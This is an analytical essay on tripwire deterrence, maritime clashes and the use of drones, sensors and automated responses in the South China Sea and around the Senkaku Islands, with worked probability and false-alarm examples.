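Suppose G is 10 and L is 200. The challenger then advances if p is below 10/200, or 5%. If a crewed post carries an 8% chance of a wider war, the expected loss is 16 and the challenger stays out. If an uncrewed post carries a 2% chance, the expected loss is 4 and the challenger advances. These numbers are all invented, and real governments could not estimate p to within a few percentage points. Two officials in the same government might disagree about it by a factor of ten.

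In Berlin, the soldiers and the president who would have had to respond were all American. At Second Thomas Shoal, p depends on decisions by two governments. Manila has to treat the deaths of its men as an armed attack, and Washington then has to fight. If the chance of the first is 40% and the chance of the second, given the first, is 20%, p is 8%. Doubt about either decision is enough to bring p below the threshold.

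A challenger can also avoid the tripwire by moving in small steps. Schelling's example was a child told by his parents not to go into the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, never doing anything much worse than what they have already allowed. Suppose the challenger splits its gain of 10 into five steps worth 2 each, and each step carries a 0.5% chance of war. The expected loss from a step is 1, so every step is worth taking. All five steps together gain it the full 10 at a total risk of about 2.5%, half the 5% that would have deterred it from taking everything at once. Blocking one supply boat and claiming to have "permitted" a medical evacuation are both steps of roughly this kind.

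### Testing the theory

*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast 2021) argues that small garrisons deter much less than Schelling believed. One reason is that soldiers' deaths do not reliably make a public want war. In the autumn of 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15%. The United States eventually withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing peacekeepers there in 1983 and 1993. The other reason is that an attacker may expect to achieve a *fait accompli*, winning so quickly and becoming so hard to dislodge that even an angry defender decides not to intervene.

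Their best evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim put the number at up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans were left. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, on condition that it was fast enough to deny the Americans "time to come to their senses".

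The change in the garrison was only one of several between Kim's two requests. The communists also won the Chinese civil war, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The United States did fight in 1950, whether or not the few Americans in the South had much to do with its decision. Stalin had underestimated p, so the small force failed to prevent the attack and a wider war followed.

Reiter and Poast also argue that a large British force in Belgium would have deterred Germany in 1914 and that a token one would not have. German planners did worry about how soon British troops could arrive, but nobody can test what they would have done if a large force had already been there. The archival evidence on Berlin is more damaging to Schelling's argument. It contains no sign that Stalin or Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin, so the garrison may have had no attack to deter. *The Truth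 About Tripwires* recommends sending enough troops to change the local balance of forces, but the disintegrating ship at Second Thomas Shoal could not hold that many.

Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the effect on public opinion with survey experiments. In the first, described in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (Good Authority, 2018), they showed 1,200 online participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacks another. They randomly varied 15 features, including the number of American troops in the victim's territory, and measured support for American intervention.

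| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops present | None | about +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops present | None | about +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | about +5 |
| Even odds of success | Near-certain success | about −6 |
| Success unlikely | Near-certain success | about −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | about −8 |
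| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | about −17 |

Nobody had attacked the American troops in these scenarios, so the experiment tested only the effect of their presence. Musgrave and Ward tested the effect of attacks in two more experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Attacks on the troops raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than a concern for reputation. They concluded that claims about tripwires should be less confident until there is more research. The Cato Institute, a think tank that wants a smaller American military role abroad, introduced their work as showing that tripwires are "misguided", a much stronger claim than a modest positive effect supports.

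*Trivial Tripwires?* (2022), by Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg, who ran the drone wargames, surveyed European foreign-policy experts about different American deployments. It found that both fighting capability and resolve mattered to allies, so a small force on an ally's soil reassured them less than tripwire theory implies. Because reassuring an ally is different from deterring an enemy, this finding is relevant to how safe Manila feels, but only indirectly to what Beijing will do.

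### What can be said for small garrisons

Even a three-point shift in a survey can matter a good deal if the possible loss is large enough. With L at twenty times G, a challenger that puts the chance of war at 4% advances and one that puts it at 6% does not. Public surveys also do not measure what a president would do, and real deaths may move public opinion more easily than a paragraph about invented ones. Michael Tomz, whose work Reiter and Poast cite, found that people disapproved more of a president who backed down from a threat to expel an invader if 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. The United States has made its commitment to the Philippines publicly and often, so backing down there would also be politically damaging.

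*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that scholars have underrated the political power of small forces because they take few resources to send. It holds that nationalism makes it hard for the defender to back down once its own people are in danger. This is compatible with Musgrave and Ward's finding about revenge, but at Second Thomas Shoal it would constrain Manila much more than Washington.

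Some statistical evidence also supports stationing forces on an ally's territory. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) used data since the Second World War to compare American forces stationed there with forces kept nearby. Deterrence improved with the share of American capability on the ally's soil and worsened with the share kept nearby. This result is compatible with Reiter and Poast's argument, however, because large bases in allied countries add fighting power as well as people who might die.

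The Sierra Madre's crew has probably helped to deter a Chinese seizure. China could probably have taken the ship at any time in the past decade but has not, whereas in 2012 it took control of Scarborough Shoal, where the Philippines had no permanent post. Two reefs are a small sample, though, and Beijing may simply be waiting for the hull to collapse. The crew has not deterred ramming, boarding or beatings, but China's use of axes and batons instead of guns suggests that it has considered how much force would trigger a military response.

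### Where an armed attack begins

The threshold comes from the Mutual Defense Treaty, which the United States and the Philippines signed in 1951. Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article III** provides for consultation when either country thinks an external armed attack in the Pacific threatens its security.
- **Article IV** declares that each country "would act to meet the common dangers in accordance with its constitutional processes" after an armed attack on the other in the Pacific.
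- **Article V** extends this to attacks on either country's metropolitan territory, on island territories under its jurisdiction in the Pacific, and on its armed forces, public vessels or aircraft there.

These articles do not oblige the United States to fight. It could act by sending ships, imposing sanctions or supplying weapons. Reiter and Poast point out that American negotiators deliberately wrote such loopholes into several treaties after 1945.

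The crew also matters legally. In 2016 an international tribunal found that Second Thomas Shoal lies in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone and is under water at high tide, so no country can own it as territory. A claim under Article V would therefore rest on the commissioned ship and the servicemen aboard. If the ship broke up and its crew left, China could occupy the reef without attacking anything the treaty clearly covers.

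Filipinos had long worried that, under the Mutual Defense Treaty, the South China Sea might not count as "the Pacific" and the coast guard might not count as armed forces. The Bilateral Defense Guidelines of May 2023 settled both points by applying Articles IV and V to armed attacks on either country's forces, public vessels or aircraft, including those of their coast guards, anywhere in the South China Sea. The guidelines also recognise grey-zone tactics as a threat, but do not define an armed attack. After Chinese ships blocked and collided with two Philippine vessels that October, the United States renewed its warning that it would defend the Philippines (Gomez 2023, *US warns it will defend Philippines after Chinese vessels incidents*).

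International law has no clear threshold for an armed attack either. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force qualify. The United States has traditionally taken a broader view, in which any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. A fight with axes might therefore count as an armed attack under the US view but not under the court's.

Marcos tried to define a threshold at a security conference in Singapore on 31 May 2024, saying that the killing of a Filipino citizen by a wilful act would be "very, very close to what we define as an act of war". He thought Manila's treaty partners held the same standard. At the same conference, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called the US commitment to defend the Philippines ironclad but would not speculate about what would follow such a death.

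The clash in which the sailor lost his thumb came 17 days later. When a line is clear, a challenger knows what to avoid but can also treat everything short of it as comparatively safe. Marcos's line also depends on whether a killing was wilful. A crew that rams a small boat hard enough to take off a thumb could easily kill someone without meaning to, and the two governments would immediately have to argue over intent.

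That argument would be harder to make if software had been steering. Suppose an uncrewed Chinese patrol boat runs down a Philippine inflatable and two men drown. Beijing could blame a fault, and Manila might welcome the excuse. But someone sent the boat and set how closely it should pass, and Manila might reasonably call that decision wilful. If the Philippine public believed that China was sending such boats because it could blame a fault for any collision, Marcos would find it politically difficult to accept the explanation.

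### Replacing the crew

The Philippines could remove the crew from the Sierra Madre and leave cameras, radar and a few sea drones behind. Machines need fuel and repairs but not drinking water every few weeks, so China would have fewer supply boats to block. Nobody would be on the reef to be injured. Keeping a crew there puts people at risk every day, including the many days when China does not intend to seize anything, and some of the risk of war comes from those routine encounters.

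The post would deter less, however, because a challenger could expect a milder response to the loss of machines, as in Lin-Greenberg's wargames. Marcos's test would not be met if no Filipino died. Manila could still argue that the treaty applies, since Article V covers "public vessels" without mentioning who is aboard. But an American president who wanted to stay out could easily describe the seizure as China removing some equipment from a wreck. In the invented example, the chance that Manila treats the seizure as an armed attack might fall from 40% to 20%, and the chance that Washington then fights from 20% to 10%. The combined chance that Washington fights would then be 2%, the level at which the challenger advances.

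It would be better to add sensors to the post and keep its crew. After a clash in July 2026, China and the Philippines each accused the other of striking first, and Philippine sailors had to film the clash while it was happening. Fixed cameras with a secure link to shore would provide a longer record of who approached whom. As of October 2026, the post still had its crew.

### Automating the response

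Replacing the garrison weakens the threat, while automating the response would strengthen it, possibly far too much. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme case, a Doomsday Machine whose computer would destroy the world if an enemy crossed a stated line. A rival could hardly doubt that the threat would be carried out. Kahn rejected the machine largely because nobody could control it and a failure would kill too many people.

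Nobody proposes anything like that for a reef, but the same trade-off applies on a small scale. Suppose an automated response raised the chance of a wider war after a seizure from 8% to 90%. The challenger's expected loss would rise from 16 to 180. But if it would gain only 10, an expected loss of 16 was already enough to deter it, so the extra commitment adds no deterrence. It would help only if the defender had badly underestimated how much the challenger wanted the reef or overestimated the deterrent effect of the crew.

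False alarms would make the automated system dangerous even if it deterred every attack. If the software had a 0.5% chance each year of starting a war over an attack that had not happened, the chance over ten years would be about 5%. That equals the risk that was supposed to deter the challenger, but both sides would face it even if the challenger did nothing. These figures are invented too, but the false torpedo reports in the Tonkin Gulf show how easily sensors can produce evidence of an attack that never happened.

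A more realistic version would be a gun on the Sierra Madre that fired automatically at any boat within 50 metres. On 20 July 2026, such a gun might well have killed the eight Chinese servicemen in the inflatable before anyone swung a baton. China would then have had the dead and the claim to self-defence, and the United States could have argued that the treaty did not apply because its ally had fired first.

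A rule that treated any injury to a Filipino serviceman as grounds for force would also have strengthened the commitment in June 2024, but it would have removed the days Manila used to decide what had happened. Bersamin and Teodoro contradicted each other in public during those days, which probably made the commitment look weaker to Beijing. The delay also left Marcos free to call the attack deliberate without calling it an armed attack, a choice the rule would have taken away on the afternoon of 17 June. Five weeks after the clash, the two governments had an understanding on supplies.

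Schelling's kind of deterrence depends on both some risk that events will escape control and time for the frightened side to back away. Software could reasonably send the alarm, preserve the video and alert officials in Manila and Washington within seconds. The officials could then begin Article III consultations the same day, and none of these steps would commit anyone to shoot.

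## Surveillance, sea drones and a fatal collision at Scarborough Shoal

China has controlled Scarborough Shoal since 2012, and the Philippines has no garrison there and relies on patrols. On 11 August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard cutter collided while chasing a Philippine patrol boat, apparently killing two Chinese coast guardsmen. Nobody has suggested that drones or automation played any part. Since then, both countries and their partners have put more sensors and drones into these waters, which makes boats easier to find and probably easier to chase.

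### Two Chinese ships and a patrol boat

The Philippine Coast Guard had sent the BRP Teresa Magbanua and the smaller BRP Suluan to escort a vessel with fuel and supplies for 35 Filipino fishing boats. TWZ's *Chinese Destroyer Rips Bow Off Chinese Coast Guard Cutter* (2025) places the encounter about 10.5 nautical miles east of the shoal. The Chinese cutter, CCG 3104, was chasing the Suluan and firing a water cannon, while the destroyer Guilin came in fast from the Suluan's starboard side to cut it off.

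According to The Maritime Executive's *After One Year, China Acknowledges Fatal South China Sea Collision*, the Suluan accelerated out of danger, which left the destroyer's hull right in front of the cutter. The impact crushed about 30 feet (9 metres) of the cutter's bow and disabled the ship, while the destroyer had only dents and scrapes.

The cutter seems to have turned sharply to starboard just before the impact, and Philippine Coast Guard spokesman Jay Tarriela blamed the collision on that turn. The Philippine military chief, General Romeo Brawner, said the next day that the destroyer had actually been trying to ram the Suluan, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Coast Guard Appears to Run MOB Search After Collision* (2025). The Chinese ships had come close enough to twist the flagpole on the Suluan's stern. The defence publisher Janes saw the collision as a sign that Beijing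 had authorised its navy to ram, a tactic previously associated with the coast guard. But a captain who only wanted to block the Suluan could have passed just as close, and the destroyer's orders are not public.

Philippine video shows four men at the cutter's bow just before the impact, apparently putting out a fender, and nobody there just afterward. The Philippine Coast Guard immediately offered medical aid and help recovering anyone overboard. Chinese ships launched small boats and searched the area, and another cutter towed the damaged one away that night.

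China's coast guard said it had driven the Philippine vessels away in a "professional, standardised, legitimate and legal" operation, and did not mention a collision. Four days later China's defence ministry accused the Philippine ships of high-speed ramming and of turning across the bows of Chinese ships. Manila denied this and said it bore no responsibility, according to Bloomberg's *China, Philippines Trade Blame Over Collision in Contested Sea* (2025).

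Beijing said nothing about casualties for almost a year. On 5 August 2026 the People's Armed Police, which runs the coast guard, announced honours for four "martyrs", including Yi Xinyu, aged 21, and Cheng Long, aged 25. AFP's *China confirms sailors died in 2025 South China Sea collision* (2026) quotes official profiles saying both men died on 11 August 2025 in a "rights defense operation". Reuters' *Two Chinese coast guard personnel marked as “martyrs”* (2026) more cautiously calls the announcement the "first apparent acknowledgement" of deaths. The link between the deaths and the collision rests on the date, but observers know of no other serious incident that day.

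### Why it did not escalate

The collision did not escalate mainly because both damaged ships were Chinese, so Beijing had no foreign attack to avenge. Manila also had no casualties. China's silence about its dead helped too, because it reduced pressure at home to punish someone for them. Beijing had a pretext for escalating, since its defence ministry was already blaming Philippine ships for the danger, but it apparently preferred not to draw attention to its own poor seamanship.

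Both ships were Chinese, so better communication between rivals would not have prevented this collision. The two crews served the same government, had the same aim and could presumably talk by radio, but they had very little time. Suppose each ship was making 25 knots, or about 13 metres a second, on courses at right angles. The distance between them would shrink by about 18 metres a second, so from 500 metres apart they would collide in 27 seconds. Software that shared both ships' courses and warned of a collision might have helped. But a ship with orders to pass within a few metres of a fleeing boat has little room for correction, whether a person or a machine is steering.

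A direct hit on the Suluan instead could easily have been much worse and could have killed many of its crew. The Suluan is about 44 metres long and the destroyer more than 150. Even the cutter, a converted navy corvette considerably bigger than the Suluan, lost 9 metres of its bow.

If the destroyer had hit the Suluan, the politics would have been worse too. The US-Philippine treaty covers coast guard vessels, and deaths aboard the Suluan might have crossed the red line President Marcos set in 2024, the wilful killing of a Filipino. Within a day, his military chief, Brawner, called the destroyer's manoeuvre an attempted ramming, even though no Filipino had been hurt. After several deaths, Marcos would have found it hard to overrule Brawner and call the collision an accident. Beijing would also have struggled to describe a collision involving a guided-missile destroyer as law enforcement.

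Manila would probably not have invoked the treaty over the ramming of the Suluan if no one aboard had died. On 31 August 2024 a Chinese coast guard ship hit the Teresa Magbanua near Sabina Shoal, another disputed reef. The Philippine Coast Guard said the Chinese ship had "deliberately rammed and collided" with the Teresa Magbanua three times (Rahmat, 2024, *Philippine 97 m OPV sustains damages after collision with China Coast Guard*). Manila protested but did not invoke the treaty.

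Navies have since become more prominent around Scarborough Shoal. In June 2026 Chinese and Philippine navy ships had a rare stand-off nearby (Zheng, 2026, *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal*). That October, China's military said it had stepped up its combat readiness patrols around the shoal (Reuters, *China ratchets up tensions with patrols around disputed shoal*). The presence of more warships makes a repeat of the Guilin's manoeuvre more likely.

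### What each side has deployed

Most of the Chinese presence is still crewed. AMTI found that in the first half of 2026, several coast guard cutters often patrolled together in a ring about 30 nautical miles from the shoal, with six to eight militia boats inside it. On an average day, China had about five coast guard ships there, while the Philippines had one or two government ships.

China has also installed floating equipment. On 25 May 2026, a 6-by-6-metre platform with an antenna appeared inside the shoal's lagoon. Philippine officials said it was illegally gathering data and might be a first step towards building an island. Chinese scientists had put it there to monitor the ecosystem, according to Global Times' *Alleged 'new structure' on China's Huangyan Dao is a temporary research facility* (2026), which uses the Chinese name for the shoal. A research platform can also be useful to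 a navy, so both descriptions could be true. The platform was gone by 17 June, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines says floating platform removed from Scarborough Shoal* (2026). Two buoys from October 2025 and several newer objects were still there in early July.

The Philippines is getting most of its new drones from allies. In June 2026 the United States announced the transfer of four Tritons, solar-powered sea drones that can navigate themselves on the surface and underwater. They cost about $13 million in total (Chavez, 2026, *Philippines deploys US-made Triton naval drones in its western waters*). A Triton can patrol on the surface for up to 30 days, or dive to 100 metres and stay under for 10 days. It can carry cameras, thermal imagers and sonar, and the navy plans to use it to watch undersea cables and Chinese vessels. The drones were only "set to deploy" at that point, despite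 the article's headline. Australia has given the Philippine Coast Guard more aerial and underwater drones, which analysts expect to help it record Chinese intrusions (Maitem, 2026, *Philippines taps ‘smarter, cheaper’ Australian drones to deter China*).

The name Triton also belongs to the American MQ-4C, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft. According to the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, a Beijing think tank, the MQ-4C had replaced an older crewed aircraft on flights over the South China Sea by 2024. In June 2026 the think tank said that Washington was relying more on drones and on the Philippines for reconnaissance there (Zhang, 2026, *US shifts South China Sea reconnaissance towards drones, Philippines*).

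The think tank's director, Hu Bo, thinks this makes misjudgment more likely. In South China Morning Post's *US drone use in South China Sea increases risk*, he argues that a pilot thousands of miles away has less precise control than one in the cockpit, and that radio interference could reduce that control further. He also says the operators usually work during the American day, so Chinese crews have to intercept the drones at night as well. The 2023 collision over the Black Sea shows that the danger is real, although the Russian pilot caused it and Hu has an obvious reason to want fewer American flights. His colleague Lei Xiaolu adds that the existing codes for unplanned encounters, such as CUES, do not apply to uncrewed military craft.

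Private companies also operate drones in these waters. On 16 June 2026 a Lightfish, a small sea drone made by the California company Seasats, filmed a Chinese destroyer of the same class as the Guilin about 105 km north-west of Luzon, the main Philippine island. Seasats released the video in late July. The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026) puts the drone's price at about $240,000 and says it can stay at sea for up to six months. Seasats says the drone's low profile often lets it go undetected and it has met Chinese warships several times over the years.

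A destroyer captain who does notice a Lightfish has no easy way to know who sent it. Its maker, Seasats, is a private firm but has more than $100 million in US government contracts. A similar hull could also carry a warhead. If the captain sank the drone, the US government could call it private property or treat its loss as an attack on American interests. The Philippine embassy in Washington responded to the video by reminding "all parties" to avoid escalating tensions.

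Other systems exist only as proposals. In July 2026 researchers at the China Coast Guard Academy and Dalian Maritime University published a design for defending small islands against swarms of cheap drones, using drones in the air, on the surface and underwater. Sputnik's *中国研究在南海岛礁构建“机器人堡垒”防御体系* (2026) says each island would serve as a fixed node in a network that detects a threat, decides and acts. If the enemy damaged some of the communication links, drones with AI chips could keep working with some autonomy.

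The proposal is an academic paper, although The Star's headline, *Chinese coastguard proposes turning South China Sea isles into robotic fortress* (2026), makes it sound like official policy. Neither report describes any such system in service. Still, the design shows how a lost link could make a defence less controllable during a crisis. The Philippine defence secretary said in August 2026 that the Philippines would also develop and buy more drones, according to CNA's *Philippines seeking to expand military drone capabilities, says defence chief* (2026).

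### From a contact to a cutter

Drones and buoys are most useful when someone combines what they detect. A coast guard that wants to stop boats from reaching a shoal has to find them among hundreds of others, decide which ones matter and get a ship there in time. The process generally works like this:

1. **Collect transponder signals.** Larger ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their name, position, course and speed every few seconds when they are moving. Shore stations, other ships and satellites receive the signals. A crew can switch the transponder off or enter a false name.
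2. **Look for hulls with radar.** Radar detects a ship whether or not it is broadcasting, but the curve of the Earth limits its range.
3. **Add satellite images.** An ordinary satellite photograph needs daylight and a clear sky. Imaging radar works at night and through cloud. Either may be hours old by the time an analyst sees it.
4. **Match the reports.** If a ship was making 12 knots at 10:00, software expects to find it 4 nautical miles further on at 10:20. A hull near that point in a satellite image is probably the same ship. A hull with no matching signal becomes a "dark" contact.
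5. **Classify each contact.** Software estimates from its length, speed and movements whether it is a trawler, a tanker or a patrol boat.
6. **Flag what looks unusual.** A trawler that is not fishing might trigger an alert, as might a ship whose transponder goes silent near the shoal.
7. **Check and respond.** An officer looks at the alert, may send a drone or an aircraft to get pictures, and decides whether to send a cutter.

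The range limit in step 2 explains a lot about who patrols where. In nautical miles, a radar's range to the horizon is roughly

2.2 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the target, both in metres. A cutter with its antenna at 25 metres can detect a fishing boat 4 metres high from about 15 miles. A coastal radar on a 400-metre hill could detect the same boat from about 48 miles, but Scarborough Shoal is about 120 miles from Luzon. Manila therefore needs ships, aircraft, satellites or drones to watch it.

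Comparing sources matters because each one misses things. On 27 May 2026, a Chinese cutter met a Philippine fisheries vessel, the BRP Datu Pagbuaya, near the shoal. AMTI was tracking both by transponder, and satellite imagery showed other ships nearby that were not transmitting.

### Ten false alerts a day

Even an accurate system will mostly raise false alarms if what it is looking for is rare. Suppose the software examines 1,000 contacts a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, meaning that it intends to attack. That is 0.1 hostile contacts a day, or one every ten days. The software detects 99% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it will produce:

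- 0.1 × 99% = 0.099 true alerts
- 999.9 × 1% = about 10 false alerts

The share of alerts that are real is therefore 0.099 / (0.099 + 9.999), or about 1%. In ten days the officers on watch see about 100 false alerts and one real one. Someone who hears that the software is "99% accurate" might well assume the opposite. Improving detection to 100% would barely change the result, whereas reducing false alarms would help a lot:

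| Harmless contacts wrongly flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 a day | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1 a day | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 every ten days | 50% |

A second sensor with the same error rates would also raise the share to about 50% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Often they won't be, since a militia trawler moving strangely, for example, would look suspicious to both sensors.

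An officer who has seen 100 false alerts may ignore the next one, even if it is real. An officer with strong automation bias may treat every alert as a threat and send armed crews to meet ten harmless boats a day. Sending an unarmed drone to look first is an inexpensive way to avoid both errors, as long as the boat's crew does not mistake the drone for an attack.

These figures apply to attacks, which are rare. Philippine government ships, by contrast, met Chinese cutters at Scarborough on most days in the first half of 2026, and AMTI could track many of those encounters from transponder signals alone. Software that only had to find Philippine patrol boats would probably be right most of the time. Automated surveillance is therefore much better at finding ships for China to block than at warning anyone of an imminent attack.

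### What Chinese officers may do when they get there

China's Coast Guard Law, in force since 1 February 2021, gives officers wide powers in "waters under China's jurisdiction", a phrase it does not define. These articles matter most in an encounter:

- **Article 21** deals with foreign warships and other government ships. Officers may order them to leave and, if they refuse and pose a serious threat, expel them or tow them away by force.
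- **Article 22** allows "all necessary measures", including weapons, when foreigners violate China's sovereignty or jurisdiction at sea, or are about to.
- **Article 47** allows hand-held weapons against a foreign boat that is fishing illegally and refuses to stop, if other measures have failed.
- **Article 48** allows ship-mounted weapons in certain cases, such as when the coast guard itself comes under attack.
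- **Article 49** lets officers fire without warning if there is no time to warn or if a warning could cause greater harm.

A separate coast guard order took effect on 15 June 2024, two days before the clash with axes at Second Thomas Shoal. It lets officers detain foreigners suspected of illegally crossing China's border for up to 30 days, or 60 in complicated cases. China published boundary lines around Scarborough Shoal in November 2024 and declared a nature reserve there in September 2025. Beijing could therefore consider a Filipino who fishes in the lagoon to be breaking border and conservation rules as well as fishing illegally. The tribunal that ruled on Second Thomas Shoal in 2016 also rejected China's sweeping claims to the South China Sea but did not decide who owns Scarborough Shoal.

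In practice China has used much less force than the law allows. *CCG takes necessary measures against Philippine Coast Guard vessel* (Global Times, 2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 China's coast guard cited the law after using warnings, "navigation control" and water cannon against the Teresa Magbanua. It accused the Philippine ship of approaching a Chinese research vessel east of the Pratas Islands. But a nervous officer facing a fast drone that does not answer the radio could easily decide that Article 49 applies.

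Earlier detection gives officers more chances to use these powers. Suppose a Philippine boat is heading for the shoal at 15 knots, and a Chinese cutter that makes 25 knots has to intercept it 10 nautical miles from the shoal. If China detects the boat 25 miles from the shoal, the boat will reach the interception point in an hour, so only a cutter within 25 miles of that point can get there in time. If China detects the boat 55 miles from the shoal, the boat will take three hours and a cutter can come from up to 75 miles away, which makes the area from which a cutter can respond nine times as large.

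China has been intercepting Philippine vessels farther from the shoal, mainly by using more ships. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Holding the Line* (2025) found that China added patrols east of the shoal between August 2024 and May 2025 to intercept these vessels, which led to frequent encounters. No public evidence shows how much automated surveillance contributed.

The extra warning could also make an encounter safer, because three hours gives a captain time to ask headquarters for instructions and the two governments time to talk. Whether they use that time to calm things down or to send a second cutter depends on what Beijing wants from its patrols.

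### The case for more cameras

Supporters of shared surveillance argue that it deters coercion and settles disputes about what happened. The August 2025 collision supports the second claim well. Without the Philippine video, China could have said that the Suluan rammed its cutter, and outsiders would have had little way to check. Instead, Beijing had to argue that Philippine manoeuvres had created the danger. A Philippine senator also reported within a day that two Chinese had died, the same number that Chinese notices gave a year later.

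The evidence that publicity deters is weaker. Manila showed photographs of the floating platform at a briefing on 10 June 2026, and China had removed it a week later. Publicity may not explain the removal, because China had called the platform temporary and a survey expedition that visited the shoal had already ended in late May. Chinese coast guard ship-days at the shoal have risen by more than 70% in a year despite steady publicity. In July 2026 Chinese ships fired water cannon at Philippine vessels near a disputed shoal while a television crew was aboard one of them (Watson, Wright et al., 2026, *Chinese ship shoots water cannon at Philippine vessel with CNN crew*).

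Publicity might still be restraining China from doing something worse, such as shooting or making arrests. This restraint would be hard to detect in patrol counts.

Footage can also inflame a dispute. In the video of the 2025 collision, the Philippine crew cheers at the impact, moments before their coast guard offered medical help. If Beijing had announced the two deaths that week, Chinese viewers could have directed their anger at the Filipino crew. The two coast guards could instead exchange video privately, as admirals compared photographs at INCSEA reviews, and settle the facts with less risk of inflaming the dispute. But Manila would give up the public pressure it is counting on, and China would have to admit to its rival what it did not tell its own public for a year.

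## Drones over the Senkaku, Kinmen and Pratas islands

Drones also fly over the disputed islands, where a defender has to decide whether to shoot. A fighter pilot usually responds to a crewed intruder by flying alongside and signalling it to leave, and the two pilots can see each other. A drone has nobody aboard to see the fighter, and its operator may not be listening to the radio. The drone may also belong to a hobbyist or have lost contact with its operator.

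Doing nothing also has a downside, because a rival can later cite unopposed flights as evidence that it controls the airspace, much as Beijing can with coast guard patrols. But shooting down a drone is risky when both governments claim that airspace. Opinio Juris' *Does Japan's Pledge to Shoot Down Chinese Drones Violate International Law?* (2013) points out that Japan and China could both act in good faith, comply with international law and still end up in a military conflict. Japan would think it was removing an intruder, while China would see an attack on its own aircraft over its own territory.

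### Japan's threat and China's reply

On 9 September 2013, Japan scrambled fighters because an unidentified drone was flying near the disputed Senkakus. Japan's defence ministry did not know whose it was and said it had not entered Japanese airspace, according to The Washington Times (2013). *Japan May Shoot Down Chinese Drones* (Keck, 2013) reports that China later confirmed the drone belonged to its military.

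Some later accounts put the drone inside Japan's airspace, but The Japan Times (2013) places it in the air defence identification zone, a much wider area where a state asks aircraft to identify themselves but has no sovereignty. On 11 October, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe approved a defence ministry plan to shoot down foreign drones that entered Japanese airspace and ignored warnings to leave. Based on the ministry's own account of the September drone's flight, the plan would not have applied to it.

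An unnamed source disclosed the plan to the press, and China's defence ministry responded publicly. Its spokesman, Geng Yansheng, said that shooting down Chinese aircraft would be "an act of war of sorts" and that China would take "firm countermeasures", according to SHINE's *Japan's PM talks up threat of war as jets scrambled*. Each government had now said in advance how it would react. In November, China declared its own air defence identification zone over the East China Sea. Japan Cabinet Secretariat's *Provocative acts by Chinese government and other vessels* describes this as suggesting that the airspace above the islands is Chinese.

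In May 2017 four Chinese ships entered the territorial waters around the Senkakus, and the Japan Coast Guard saw what appeared to be a drone flying from the ships. The Japanese government's chief spokesman, Yoshihide Suga, called it "a new form of activity by China" and protested against a "unilateral escalation", Daily Maverick reported. Japan did not shoot it down. The islands are about 410 km from Okinawa, so a jet flying at 900 km/h would need some 27 minutes to get there, about as long as a small drone's battery lasts.

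### What Japan loosened in 2023

Article 84 of Japan's Self-Defense Forces Law lets the defence minister order "necessary measures" to make an intruding aircraft land or leave. As late as February 2023, the government still interpreted this to allow weapons only in self-defence or to avoid a clear and present danger, so Abe's approval of the 2013 plan does not seem to have changed the legal standard.

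Balloons prompted the change. The United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, and Japanese officials faced questions about similar objects over Japan. Taro Kono, who was defence minister when one appeared in June 2020, wrote in *Chinese Spy Ballon and Japan* (2023) that his ministry had analysed its origin and appearance in detail before deciding what to do, a step that a slow balloon allows time for.

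On 16 February the ruling coalition approved a plan to let Japanese forces fire on such objects to keep air traffic safe and protect people and property on the ground, according to The Japan Times (2023). The government could do this by reinterpreting the law, without a vote to amend it. Defence minister Yasukazu Hamada confirmed that drones could be targets, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan includes drones in new rules for downing flying objects*.

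The new rule suits a balloon drifting across airline routes over Honshu better than a drone at the Senkakus. Nobody lives on the islands, and an unarmed surveillance drone overhead may not endanger any other aircraft. The rule justifies firing on grounds of danger, but Japan's reason for firing at the Senkakus would be sovereignty. A minister could probably stretch the rule to cover such a drone, but Beijing cannot tell from the text whether he would.

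### Half an hour of radar

Crewed Chinese and Japanese fighters had a dangerous encounter on 6 December 2025. *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2025) says that J-15s from the Chinese carrier Liaoning intermittently directed their radar at Japanese F-15s over the sea south-east of Okinawa. They did so from about 16:32 to 16:35 and again, at a different F-15, from about 18:37 to 19:08.

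A fighter uses its radar both to search and to aim missiles. China's foreign ministry said the J-15s were only searching, which it called normal for flight safety. The Japanese defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, replied that a pilot who detects the beam cannot clearly tell its purpose, and that nobody looking out for other traffic would switch the radar on and off like that (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Remarks by Defense Minister against China's Claims on the Radar Incident*, 2025). The F-15s were too far away to see the Chinese fighters, and their pilots endured the intermittent radar for half an hour without firing. An armed drone programmed to treat an aiming radar as an attack would have had to classify the beam without clear evidence, and might have done so within seconds.

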